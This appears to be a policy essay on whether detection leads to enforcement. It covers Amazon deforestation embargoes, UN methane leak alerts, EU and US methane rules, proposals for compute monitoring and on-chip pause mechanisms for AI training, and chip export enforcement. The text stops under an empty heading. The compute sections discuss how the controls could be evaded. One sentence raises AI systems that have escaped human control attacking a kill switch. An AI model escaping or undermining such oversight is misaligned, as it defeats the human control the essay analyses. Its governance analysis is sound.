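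Experts disagree about whether newer market pressure has reduced deforestation. Nathalia Crusco, a researcher at MapBiomas, told Mongabay that growing demand for sustainable products was likely one reason for the decline, along with stronger enforcement and better monitoring. Instituto Centro de Vida's *Unauthorized deforestation continues to be the norm in the Brazilian Amazon* concludes that recent signals from European and Chinese buyers have had no significant effect on the ground. Neither view is based on a study that isolates the effect of buyers.

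Stronger enforcement is the best single explanation for the 2023 fall in deforestation, because it fits both the contrast with the Cerrado and the pattern in protected areas. The records don't show how much of the fall came from sanctions and how much from the expectation that a new president would bring them back.

### What "5% to 65%" means

The share of cleared land with an official response rose from 5% to 65%, according to MapBiomas, which seems to show an even larger recovery. Accounts differ on whether the 65% refers to 2025 or to the whole period since 2019.

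MapBiomas's own report is clear that it refers to the whole period. People cleared 10.9 million hectares of native vegetation in Brazil from 2019 to 2025, and 64.6% of that area overlaps with a clearing permit, an enforcement action or both. The report also gives a series of percentages:

| Edition of the report | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a permit or enforcement action | 5% | 10% | 28% | 36% | 42% | 54% | 65% |

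Each edition's figures probably cover all clearing since 2019, although they look like figures for single years. If they did cover single years, the share for the whole period would be about 33%. If they are cumulative, the area with a permit or a sanction grew by about 1.7 million hectares between the last two editions, although people cleared fewer than 1 million hectares in 2025. At least 700,000 hectares of older clearing must therefore have been newly matched to a permit or a sanction.

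Some of these matches are probably sanctions that came too late to save the trees, though they can still punish an offender. Others may reflect better records. When MapBiomas launched its public database of permits and sanctions in 2022, it had data from the federal government and only five state-level governments.

The figure also combines two very different things. Enforcement actions overlap with 42.0% of the cleared area and permits with 29.2%. Someone who cleared land with a permit may have done nothing wrong, so the permits should not count as a response to a violation. (Nor does a permit guarantee that the clearing was legal. MapBiomas found no sign of any irregularity for just 11% of the area cleared in 2025.)

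Permits cover a much smaller share of cleared land in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. Across Acre, Amapá, Amazonas, Pará, Rondônia and Roraima, they overlap with only 3% of the land cleared since 2019, while enforcement actions overlap with 62%. In Tocantins, most of which is savanna, permits alone overlap with 69%. The 62% is not directly comparable to the 6.1% that Coelho-Junior and colleagues found for 2019 and 2020, because the newer figure includes state agencies' actions and sanctions that came years after the clearing.

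### Sanctions without a field visit

Remote embargoes account for some of the wider coverage. Before imposing one, analysts check recent clearings from PRODES against areas with a clearing permit or an earlier embargo (IBAMA, 2025). They then order the occupants to keep off the land and remove their cattle.

MapBiomas found that 86% of the area cleared in 2025 lay on properties in the rural land register, so analysts can usually identify who registered the land. However, some people register public land to claim it.

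The main advantage is scale. In a presentation on the year to July 2025, Agostinho listed 3,824 embargoed patches of land in 23 priority municipalities. They covered 57,800 hectares, an average of 15 hectares each, and officers could hardly have visited thousands of such small clearings.

IBAMA has had to defend the method to a Senate subcommittee. It argued that an embargo is a precaution to stop the damage and let the forest recover, not a punishment. It added that Supreme Court decisions require it to meet strict targets for holding offenders accountable in the Amazon. Such targets could make enforcement depend less on who is president, if the court holds IBAMA to them.

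Banks help enforce embargoes when they refuse farm loans because of them. This affects only ranchers who need bank loans, and it works only if lenders check the embargo list. IBAMA has run an operation to inspect 18 financial institutions. MapBiomas also publishes guidance on using its alerts to assess farm loans, so a rancher could be refused credit before any official has acted.

The best evidence suggests that most owners do not obey embargoes. Da Silva et al. sampled 1,289 from nearly 7,000 embargoes that IBAMA had imposed in the Amazon between 2008 and 2017, and examined the land using satellite images from 2017 to 2019. Forest was growing back on 13.1% of the embargoed sites, while 80.9% were cattle pasture and 6.0% were crops. Compliance was about as poor for embargoes from before 2010 as for later ones.

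Da Silva et al. blame the fact that officers seldom returned to check. The threat of losing credit evidently did not make most owners give up the land. An embargo could still discourage the owner or the neighbours from clearing more forest, though the study did not measure this effect. But an owner who still grazes cattle on embargoed land keeps most of what he gained by clearing it.

A remote embargo can fail in the same way, and more easily, because nobody has visited the property. Satellites could at least make follow-up cheaper by showing which embargoed sites are still in use. In one recent follow-up operation, IBAMA officers seized 52 farm machines and 72 tonnes of soy from embargoed land.

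## What governments and companies did with methane alerts

A rancher who obeys an embargo loses pasture, but an oil company that repairs a methane leak may make money by selling the gas it saves. So if alerts alone can bring about compliance anywhere, gas fields are a likely place.

Methane satellites also work well. In 2025 a team led by Stanford University released methane 481 times in the Arizona desert, timing each release for when one of 11 satellites was passing overhead. Fifteen research groups in nine countries independently judged from the images whether there was a plume and how much gas had escaped. The results appeared in *Nature* in October 2026. In clear weather, instruments designed for methane detected 92% to 100% of the plumes, according to idw's *Spezielle Sensoren erfassen Methanwolken bei klarem Wetter nahezu lückenlos* (2026), a press release from Stanford and the Max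 Planck Institute for Chemistry. Instruments adapted from other uses detected 62% to 88%, and general-purpose land scanners detected 29% to 37%. Under ideal conditions, satellites reliably detected leaks of about 50 to 200 kilograms an hour, according to Heath's *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (2026).

This does not mean that satellites find 92% of all leaks, because they miss those under cloud and any release that starts and stops between two passes. Most estimates of the amount of gas were up to 50% too high or too low, though the errors largely cancelled out. AI-based analyses produced 79% false alarms, which is a good reason for MARS, the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) alert system, to keep its human analysts. Still, officials in Gujarat had ignored pollution audits partly because they didn't believe them, and governments now have much less reason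 to doubt an alert from a dedicated methane sensor.

### Over 5,000 alerts and 46 repairs

MARS had issued more than 5,000 alerts by June 2026, according to a UNEP announcement in Pollution Online's *UNEP, Partners Ramp Up Efforts To Address Major Methane Leaks* (2026). The response rate rose from 1% in 2024 to about 12% in 2025 and 13% by mid-2026. By November 2026, UNEP had confirmed that operators had fixed 46 sources in 13 countries, as Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions* (2026) reported from the COP31 climate summit.

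UNEP counts a response when somebody investigates an alert and sends information back. An operator's reply that the plume came from a permitted release therefore counts as a response, but an unreported repair does not. UNEP applies a stricter standard to fixes, excluding repairs still under way and temporary measures that may not prevent emissions in the long term.

A single source can also trigger many alerts, so it helps to count sources. Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues (2026), in *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System*, who mostly work at the UNEP observatory that runs MARS, reported in the spring that it had notified governments and companies of 5,600 plumes from more than 1,500 oil and gas sources. It had received an explanation for just over 170 of those sources, or about 11%. Operators had fixed nearly 25, which is less than 2%. (The later total of 46 may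 include coal and waste sites, which MARS added in 2026.)

Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues explain the small number of fixes by pointing to the replies, which attributed most of the plumes to short, permitted events such as planned work or emergency releases. MARS aims to send an alert within 15 days of the satellite's observation, by which time a short release may be over, leaving nothing to repair. But this explanation relies on the minority who answered, and a company has a reason to describe a leak as a permitted release. The sources that nobody explained may include more real faults.

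Leaks vary enormously in size, so neither the response rate nor the number of fixes shows how much methane stayed out of the atmosphere. The five most recent fixes, in Canada, Iraq, Kazakhstan and Mexico, dealt with 125,000 tonnes of methane, an average of 25,000 tonnes each. A leak of 100 kilograms an hour would take more than 28 years to release 25,000 tonnes. A government could answer hundreds of alerts about brief releases and cut emissions by less than Algeria did when one alert led it to repair a leak that had lasted for decades. UNEP compares the near-term benefit of that repair to taking half a million cars off the road each year.

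UNEP says the action governments and operators have taken so far is equivalent to taking 26 million cars off the road for a year. Some operators would have fixed their leaks without hearing from UNEP, so measuring the effect of the alerts would require a comparison group of leaks that satellites detected but nobody reported to the operator.

### The countries that answer

Ten countries respond to at least 80% of their alerts. The global rate is 13%, so these ten can have received at most about 16% of all alerts, even if every other country ignored all of its own. A country with a handful of alerts a year can deal with each one individually, so its methods may not work for a country that receives hundreds.

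Guidance from the IEA and UNEP, based on the experience of countries that responded to alerts, is the best available guide to what those countries do. It starts with a named "focal point", an official who receives every alert and assigns it to a colleague, within 24 hours in the most urgent cases. That colleague needs legal authority over the operator and enough resources to follow up. Because the guidance is based on successful cases, and successful countries may have differed from the rest in other ways, it cannot show which of these steps matters most.

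Some countries with confirmed repairs are neither rich nor known for strict environmental regulation. But Algeria, Iraq and Mexico all have large state-owned oil companies. This could help, because a government that receives an alert can tell its own company to repair the leak, without a fine or a court case. UNEP also seems to see an opportunity here and plans to give targeted support to important national oil companies.

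In June 2026 UNEP and Bloomberg Philanthropies announced a programme to help countries reach an 80% response rate by 2030. It will bring together regional partners, train officials to interpret alerts and make the data easier to use. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, said that with satellite data available, "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice". But the programme mostly offers training and technical help, which would do little where a government had chosen not to act.

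### American companies and their regulators

Carbon Mapper, an American non-profit, sent 460 notices in 2026 to companies with very large methane sources in 13 US states. About half replied, according to *New satellites see thousands of methane leaks. Governments shrug* (Colman, Weise and Schonhardt, 2026). Riley Duren, Carbon Mapper's chief executive, said that states differ in how far they reward or punish companies over leaks, and that many lack staff. The lack of a national policy adds to the problem.

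Carbon Mapper's reply rate of one half is about four times the rate for MARS. One likely reason is that Carbon Mapper writes to the company that runs the site, while MARS often relies on an official to pass its alerts on. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because Carbon Mapper may count replies differently. Large American companies may also be better equipped to answer.

Carbon Mapper also works with the California Air Resources Board, which runs the only methane enforcement programme in the United States that uses satellites, so California is the obvious place to test whether legal backing leads to more repairs. A useful test would compare how long similar leaks last in California and in states where a company can ignore a notice without penalty, because reply rates would not show whether companies fixed the leaks.

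For now, the best American evidence that rules matter comes from the Permian Basin, an oil and gas region on the border between Texas and New Mexico. MethaneSAT, a satellite project led by the Environmental Defense Fund, found that emissions intensity (methane released relative to production) was more than twice as high on the Texas side. Both sides have the same geography and many of the same operators. MethaneSAT attributes the difference to New Mexico's stricter methane policies, in place since 2021, and describes the Texan standards as lax.

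This comparison is similar to the one of forest on either side of Brazil's border, but weaker because it doesn't show whether the gap opened when New Mexico changed its rules. The Environmental Defense Fund campaigns for methane regulation, which is another reason for caution. But satellites can observe both states equally well, so better detection cannot explain the difference.

The federal Super Emitter Program used detections by certified outside monitors to flag large leaks for operators to fix. On 27 October 2026 the EPA proposed to rescind it. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites legal concerns, questions whether the programme is necessary and argues that operators already get timely information from other sources. The repeal is still only a proposal, although President Trump told a rally in Texas on the day it was announced that he was "officially terminating" the methane rules. The EPA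 must take public comments for at least 48 days after publishing the proposal, so it cannot make the repeal final before mid-December.

Satellites will keep measuring methane if the programme ends. Spark Climate Solutions' *Methane Action Needs Coordination Now More Than Ever* warns of a major gap between what people measure and what they act on, and predicts that more of the work will fall to states, companies and investors. In the compliance formula, the chance of detection would stay high, but the chance that someone acts on an alert would fall.

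### Europe postpones its import rules

The European Union (EU) buys much of its oil and gas abroad, which gives it some influence over leaks in other countries. Its methane regulation took effect in August 2024. From January 2027, importers were to show that their suppliers measured and reported methane to a standard equivalent to the EU's, as a step towards curbing imports from the most polluting gas fields. This would have given exporters a commercial reason to deal with leaks.

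In *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1835* (July 2026), the European Commission advised governments to suspend penalties for importers from 2027 to 2029, though all the obligations would stay in place. This amounted to an official policy of monitoring without enforcement, except that governments could still punish "deliberate" fraud, as Argus Media reported. The advice was not binding, and the law firm Linklaters noted that governments remained free to adopt and apply penalties.

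Two days later, the US Department of Energy called the advice to pause fines for three years insufficient because it left the legal uncertainty in place and did not guarantee that all 27 member states would act alike (S&P Global's *US Department of Energy criticizes EU methane guidance as insufficient* (2026)). Sixteen EU governments had already objected in June that a recommendation would not give importers enough certainty to negotiate long-term contracts. Their objection suggests that a legal duty can influence companies even while nobody is enforcing it, if the contracts they are signing will outlast the pause.

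Political support for the rules then weakened further. *EU Weighs Delaying Methane Rules as Energy Prices Rise* (McKenna, 2026) reported that in September the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, and the head of the IEA, Fatih Birol, called for a temporary pause in the import rules. Three months earlier, Jørgensen had welcomed UNEP's programme and spoken of a responsibility to turn better data into faster action. The IEA had helped write the guidance on responding to MARS alerts.

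The Commission proposed a one-year delay in October, the European Parliament voted for three years, and negotiators settled on two. Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026), but the Council, which represents the member states, still had to formally endorse it. The deal would postpone some of the monitoring as well as the penalties. Importers' monitoring duties would begin in January 2029, and importers would have until May 2030 to show that their newer supply contracts comply.

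### The companies' case

European importers say they cannot yet comply even if they want to. FuelsEurope, which represents the fuel industry, told Agence Europe that the EU still lacked an effective compliance system and a way to accredit the people who verify emissions. It added that few importers get information from their suppliers that meets the EU's standards. This is a stronger objection than cost, because a fine cannot make a company use a verification system that doesn't exist, and it supports delaying the rules rather than repealing them.

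Companies and exporting countries are also worried about supply. New Energy World reports that the United States, Qatar, Nigeria and Algeria warned that the reporting requirements could raise costs and disrupt gas deliveries to Europe. The war in Iran had already caused an energy crisis. Jutta Paulus, a Green member of the European Parliament, replied that independent studies had found enough compliant gas on the market to supply the EU twice over. She also pointed out that leaked gas never reaches the market, so tolerating leaks reduces supply.

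In the United States, the EPA says the existing rules would force many older wells to close, especially low-producing "marginal" wells, which make up 79% of the total. It expects its proposal to save $45 billion, but its fact sheet doesn't estimate how much more methane would escape.

The EPA also argues that some oil fields have no practical way to get their gas to a sales line. Where that is true, saved gas earns nothing to offset the cost of a repair. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues likewise mention repairs that need substantial spending and take months or years. Fixing a leak therefore pays for itself only in some cases, and an alert alone is much more likely to lead to a repair in those cases.

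Antoine Halff, co-founder of the methane-tracking firm Kayrros, told Colman and colleagues that some companies had also pushed back against what they considered naming and shaming. Their objection is reasonable if most plumes come from permitted events, since a company's name beside a plume on a map may suggest a violation where there was none. But that is a reason to publish the operator's explanation next to the image. Keeping names secret would also protect companies that never explain anything, and it would remove one of the few ways UNEP, which cannot fine anyone, has to put pressure on companies.

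### Missing contacts, staff or penalties?

Many alerts probably went unanswered because MARS lacked contacts. The response rate rose from 1% to 12% in about a year, although MARS could not punish anyone in either year. Irakulis-Loitxate and colleagues report much closer engagement with governments over the same period. Carbon Mapper's higher reply rate also fits this explanation.

The evidence about staffing is thinner. It consists mainly of Duren's remark about the states and the IEA's advice to give officials enough resources. Both are believable, but neither shows how many alerts go unanswered because nobody has time for them.

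Penalties probably matter more for repairs than for replies. Answering an email takes little effort, while replacing equipment may be expensive, and the Permian comparison suggests that many of the same companies emit less where the rules are stricter. Political will is also limited. According to Colman and colleagues, 141 governments have set goals for reducing methane under the Paris climate agreement, but only 20 have outlined steps to cut methane from fossil fuels and only five have set numerical targets.

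UNEP's new programme will help separate these explanations, because it adds contacts and training without adding penalties. If responses rise towards 80% and repairs of lasting leaks rise with them, most operators needed little more than someone to tell them clearly about the leak. If responses rise but the same sources keep leaking, a lack of contacts was not the main obstacle.

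## What proposals for compute monitoring assume will follow detection

Compute monitoring has almost no record of alerts and responses. In October 2023 President Biden ordered US developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The United States, the EU and the UK have all relied on companies' own reports, and none has an independent technical way to check them (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

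Researchers have, however, worked out some proposals in detail. For each one, we can ask what monitors would detect, who would hear about it, who could act, what sanction they could impose, and what would happen if they chose not to act.

### Cloud companies as monitors and enforcers

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three ways governments could use compute. Visibility means finding out who is developing advanced AI, allocation means steering chips towards some users and away from others, and enforcement means preventing violations or responding to them. A regulator would use what it learned about compute to choose whom to investigate, then subject offenders to ordinary civil or criminal penalties or withhold chips from them.

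Sastry and colleagues leave open which authority would act on what monitoring detects, and under what law. That is reasonable in a survey of options, and the 19 co-authors differed widely over which options were desirable. But as proposed, a measure such as an international register of chips would only give a regulator information, which the regulator may or may not act on.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that American cloud companies verify the identity of their largest AI customers, as banks must do with their clients. Cloud companies already record each customer's chip-hours for billing. Under the scheme, they would issue warnings as a customer approached a set threshold, for example at 50% and 80%, and cut off anyone who reached it without passing the identity checks. They would also report customers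 who matched a high-risk profile to the US government. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme, and could have a service suspended and penalise companies that broke the rules.

Egan and Heim also describe how US regulators failed to enforce such a scheme from 1972 to 1985. The law required banks to report certain transactions, but few did. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting then rose sharply. The penalty is the likely cause because the duty to report had not changed, though a single episode without a comparison group cannot rule out other causes. The penalty fell on a bank, which was the monitor, and not on a money launderer. When a private company does the monitoring, somebody has to enforce the rules against that company too.

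*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies protect AI models from theft, keep records, check customers' claims, and cut off customers who break the rules. Cloud companies can already do some of this. They routinely suspend accounts, and they could hardly overlook a customer carrying out 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 days. But without reading a customer's code and data, they cannot tell which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

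The legal basis for sanctions was weaker than the means of detection. When Heim and colleagues wrote their proposal, the US government had no explicit power to make a cloud company halt a training run on the grounds that the model might later prove dangerous. They called for formal rules on when a developer may lose access to cloud computing, a clear division of roles between government and industry, and an appeals process.

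Cloud companies may also not want to act. Sastry and colleagues note that these companies profit from granting too much access, and therefore propose that regulators make the decisions and the companies only carry them out. The conflict of interest is stronger where the cloud company and the developer are partners or the same firm. Google trains models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to their suppliers, Microsoft and Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". A cloud company that profits from its customer's progress would have a reason to overlook violations, as did the auditors whom factories in Gujarat chose and paid.

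Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, licences for cloud companies, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps limits on partnerships. These safeguards are sensible, but they need a regulator willing to confront some of the world's largest companies.

### Agreements between governments

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a training run or data centre that breaks an international agreement. A government could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and infrared images, whistleblowers, and data on energy use, customs and finance. Three require inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two need chips that reveal their location or report unauthorised use.

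Wasil and colleagues leave the response to a violation, and how to keep it proportionate, to future work. They have a good reason to start with verification, since governments are more likely to sign an agreement if they can check that others are keeping it. But some of their methods need sanctions to work. Their precedent for rewarding whistleblowers is a US programme that pays informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions their information leads to. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million after it settled for $415 million. An AI agreement without sanctions would need another source of money for these rewards.

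*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and adds one that does name an enforcer. Under its proposed treaty, auditors would examine a developer's models, security and management above a set compute threshold. A network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that several governments have set up to test AI, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

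An institute with that power would often have to use it against its own country's companies. The British institute currently tests models by agreement with developers, who are not legally required to take part. If a government told its institute to leave a national champion alone, the other signatories would need some way to respond. Scholefield and colleagues discuss one proposal, by Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify countries and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest. They also cite research finding that treaties work better when they cover trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. They accept that any such agreement may require the public and policymakers to see the risks differently.

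### A pause built into the chip

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "pause button" that would prevent training runs above a certain size. They insist that a pause needs rules, enforcement and verification together, and warn that "governance without enforcement is ignored". Their plan combines chip registers, identity checks, export controls and production quotas with limits built into the chips.

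One such limit is a licence that would give each chip a budget of operations. Once the chip had used up its budget, it would stop or slow down severely until its owner got a new licence from a national regulator or a treaty body. This would work even for chips with no internet connection, because the licence could arrive on physical media. The idea has a commercial precedent, since Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later.

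If a regulator ignores a request for a licence, the chip stops working, whereas a rancher keeps the pasture when IBAMA ignores an alert. An official who is slow, overworked or afraid of a quarrel would therefore no longer help the violator. However, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that renewal could be automatic in normal conditions, which would remove this advantage because somebody would again have to decide to refuse.

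The proposals do not assume that the political will, institutions or technology for a pause exist yet. The international body that tracked chips might have no formal authority over states, in which case it would issue warnings for national regulators and suppliers to act on. In the table's last column, "they" means whoever is supposed to act.

| Proposal | What monitors would detect | Who would hear about it | Who could act, and how | If they decline |
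|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Large training runs, holders of chips | Regulators | Regulators, through penalties or by withholding chips | Left open |
| Egan and Heim | Customers above a compute threshold | The cloud company, then the US government | The company can end the service, and the government can order it to | Penalties for companies, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Heim and colleagues | The size and type of a customer's computing work | The cloud company, then a regulator | The company can cut the customer off, given new legislation | Spot checks and licences for cloud companies |
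| Wasil and colleagues | Unauthorised training runs and data centres | Other governments, inspectors | Left to future work | Left to future work |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Unacceptable risks in models above a threshold | AI safety institutes | The institutes can pause development | Trade restrictions are one option |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Computation above a limit, movements of chips | National and international regulators | Chips stop automatically, and states can refuse licences, seize chips or impose fines | Pressure through export controls and suppliers |

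### Which of the tools exist

Ansari's hardware survey covers 20 mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. Those that work today include cloud companies' billing records, power-use measurements, trade data and physical inspections. Ansari also rates several enforcement tools as ready, including cloud cut-offs, export controls and reporting duties for large training runs. Each enforcement tool depends on an official or a company deciding to use it.

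The tools that could remove that decision exist only as designs. In one, thousands of small circuits spread across a chip would each need regular authorisation to keep working. These would fit easily, since 10,000 of them would use less than 1% of the transistors on an H100, but the time needed to introduce them is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. In those five and a half to eight years, more companies and countries may start making advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues call such enforcement "highly speculative" and say that it cannot work without conventional penalties.

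Most of these proposals concern training, but companies also need compute to run a finished model, which is known as inference. A model can often do more with more compute for inference, for example by reasoning for longer before it answers. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's order do not cover inference, and rates 20 further mechanisms that might. Fifteen of these build on technology already in commercial use.

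These ratings assume that the company running the model cooperates and that its users have limited skill and resources. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. A commercial provider running the model would again be both the monitor and the seller of the service.

### Would measurement be enough?

Most of the UN's methane alerts went unanswered, and companies in the Permian Basin emitted less where the rules were stricter. The methane record is therefore much weaker evidence that measurement itself drives compliance than some advocates of building compute monitoring tools first claim.

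Methane is also an easier case than AI, because some operators don't know about their leaks and some repairs pay for themselves. A developer who has rented 60,000 chips for three months knows about the training run, has paid for it, and would fall behind competitors by stopping. A methane plume is itself harmful, while the size of a training run shows only that the resulting model might be dangerous. In the compliance formula, the gain from violating is larger for AI, and the loss from publicity may be small if the public cannot tell whether the developer has done anything wrong.

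Monitoring could have more effect between rivals who would both prefer to slow down but fear that the other will not. Each gains little from cheating if the other is complying, and good monitoring could reassure each side that the other is. If one side cheated, the other would probably start racing again, which requires no court or fine. This is probably the best argument for developing verification before anyone has agreed on sanctions. But it fails if one side would rather win the race, because that side will cheat as soon as it expects to get far enough ahead before the other responds.

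### Compute as a chokepoint

The best answer to doubts about enforcement is that the companies that supply compute can also take it away, whereas nobody can do the same with forests or gas fields. INPE can detect forest clearing in satellite images but cannot stop it. A cloud company that detects a forbidden training run can end it directly, without finding the offender, sending officers or waiting for a court. Detection and sanction are then almost a single act, so in the formula, the chance that somebody acts and the chance that the sanction holds could both be close to 1.

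Losing access to chips would also hurt a developer, who could not continue training without them, much as a rancher cannot continue clearing land without a tractor. A fine, by contrast, might be small next to the value of a leading model, and the developer could contest it for years.

Few companies would have to cooperate. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips, and their equipment comes from even fewer suppliers. Developers who already own chips still depend on these companies for the next generation. A developer who breaks the rules therefore risks losing access to future chips, which resembles the long-term threat that Harrington thought kept American factories compliant.

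This influence could extend to governments. Heim and colleagues describe a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with proper oversight of compute. They compare it to the US banking system, where full access depends on whether a country complies with international standards against money laundering. With the club in place, even a country with no interest in AI safety would have a commercial reason to enforce the rules.

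In the Surat pollution market, fines were automatic and plants almost always complied, which is some evidence for this kind of design. Controls inside chips would go further by making the violation itself difficult. Sastry and colleagues argue that such controls could also be narrower than export controls, because they could restrict particular uses of a chip instead of denying chips to whole countries.

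### Where a supplier cannot cut off the compute

A supplier has much less power over chips that it has already sold. Egan and Heim point out that a country cannot take back a chip or control its use after exporting it, and cases of smuggling show that governments do not always know where chips have gone. Cutting off a developer's cloud accounts does not stop it from using chips in its own data centre. Software updates could extend licensing to some existing chips, possibly after less than a year of research, but Al Ramiah and colleagues rate that version as weak against tampering. More secure versions would require new chips, and millions of older ones would remain in use for years.

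States that control their own supply can also escape the chokepoint. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the club works only while the United States and its allies stay ahead in making chips. Refusing to sell chips gives other countries a reason to build their own industry. It is also unclear who would cut off the United States. American companies dominate cloud computing, so an agreement that relied on this chokepoint would restrain other countries far more than the United States, whose government would control it. Those countries might reasonably refuse to sign.

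Suppliers would lose money by acting, and governments may share their reluctance. Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on Chinese customers using American cloud services partly because it could reduce American companies' market share. They are probably right about that effect. But the same argument can be made whenever a large customer breaks a rule, and a government that wants its cloud industry to lead the world will find it persuasive.

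Even a willing supplier can combine detection and sanction only for violations that a machine can recognise. A chip may one day count operations reliably and stop at a limit, but it cannot judge whether a model is safe, an audit was honest or a developer deserves an exemption. Many rules that governments might want depend on such judgements, so somebody would have to investigate and decide, subject to the same delays and political pressure as other regulators. A simple cap on compute avoids this problem, but it would stop harmless projects, and regulators would have to revise it as developers learned to do more with less compute.

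Officials might hesitate to cut off a major developer's computing because doing so could interrupt services that millions of people use. Similarly, Becker warned that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh. Heim and colleagues mention milder options, such as stopping a single task, reducing a customer's computing power or imposing a fine. A regulator with these options is more likely to act on an ordinary violation than one that can only shut a company down.

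Finally, a switch that can stop dangerous AI can also stop a political opponent's business or another country's hospitals. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could abuse the switch and that criminals, or even AI systems that have escaped human control, could attack it. One safeguard would be to require several parties to approve a large training run, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. No government could then approve a run alone, but each party would gain a veto, which it might use to protect its own industry. Nobody has built a prototype of such a system. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote switches is political, because many states will not accept that anyone else can disable their computers.

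These risks are a reason to limit the power to act, for example with courts, appeals and required joint decisions. But such limits make action slower and less certain. Enforcement through a chokepoint that is safe enough for most countries to accept will therefore be less automatic than the simple version of the argument implies.

### North Korea and the nuclear inspectors

Between states, there may be no supplier who can impose the sanction, in which case the injured countries have to respond themselves, as Iklé argued about arms control. Al Ramiah and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of their models for AI. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor compliance with the treaty by visiting declared sites, installing cameras, taking environmental samples and checking each country's accounts of its nuclear material. A state that breaks the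 rules can lose access to civilian nuclear technology, and the agency can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

Soon after inspections began in North Korea in 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that the country's plutonium declaration did not match the evidence. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no sanctions.

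The United States negotiated a deal in 1994 under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced it was leaving the treaty, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear weapon. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions within days of the test, more than 13 years after the board's finding.

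The inspections were still useful because they led to a deal that froze plutonium production for about eight years. But governments responded to the finding of non-compliance with bargaining rather than punishment. In terms of the inspection game, the evidence was good, but tougher enforcement would have risked war on the Korean peninsula, so the governments that could have acted had strong reasons not to.

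Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge the failure but still regard the treaty and its inspectors as the most successful model for preventing catastrophic misuse of nuclear technology. Most of the treaty's 191 members have kept to it. How much credit the inspectors deserve is uncertain, because many of those countries may never have wanted nuclear weapons. Downs and colleagues raised this objection about treaties in general.

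A compute agreement would have one advantage over the nuclear treaty if the violator depended on imported chips, since other countries could stop selling it chips without risking a war. That would hinder the violator's next training run, but it could still use the chips it owned to run a model it had already trained. To stop that model from being completed, other governments would have to detect the training run, agree on what it meant and act before it finished. They might have about three months to do this.

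## How chip export controls have been enforced

US limits on AI chip exports are the closest thing to a compute rule with an enforcement record. They control who can buy chips, not how much computing anyone does with them, but enforcing them involves much the same work as enforcing an international limit on training runs would. Officials have to find hardware in other countries, prove who controls it and penalise the people responsible.

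The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and investigates violations, while the Justice Department brings criminal cases. The first rules, from 7 October 2022, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. Quartz (2026) reported that since late 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to sell these chips to companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

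### How many chips have smugglers diverted?

A chip is "diverted" when it ends up with someone other than the buyer named in the export papers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 counts inspections and fines but does not estimate how many AI chips are diverted to China. Without a reliable estimate, nobody can work out what share of violations the bureau detects. Brazil can work out the equivalent share for deforestation by comparing DETER's alerts with the slower annual survey.

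Prosecutions give a rough idea of the scale of chip smuggling. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China. Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, describes four smaller cases totaling about $974 million. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, the five cases involve roughly 50,000 to 100,000 chips. This estimate rests mostly on allegations and leaves out any smuggling that investigators missed.

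The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* reports a larger number, from an unnamed industry source who put certain exports in the "hundreds of thousands" of chips. The sales took place during a year of confusion about the rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and many of the sellers may have believed they were legal, so the figure is not an estimate of smuggling. It also rests on one person's knowledge of the supply chain.

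### Inspectors and their caseload

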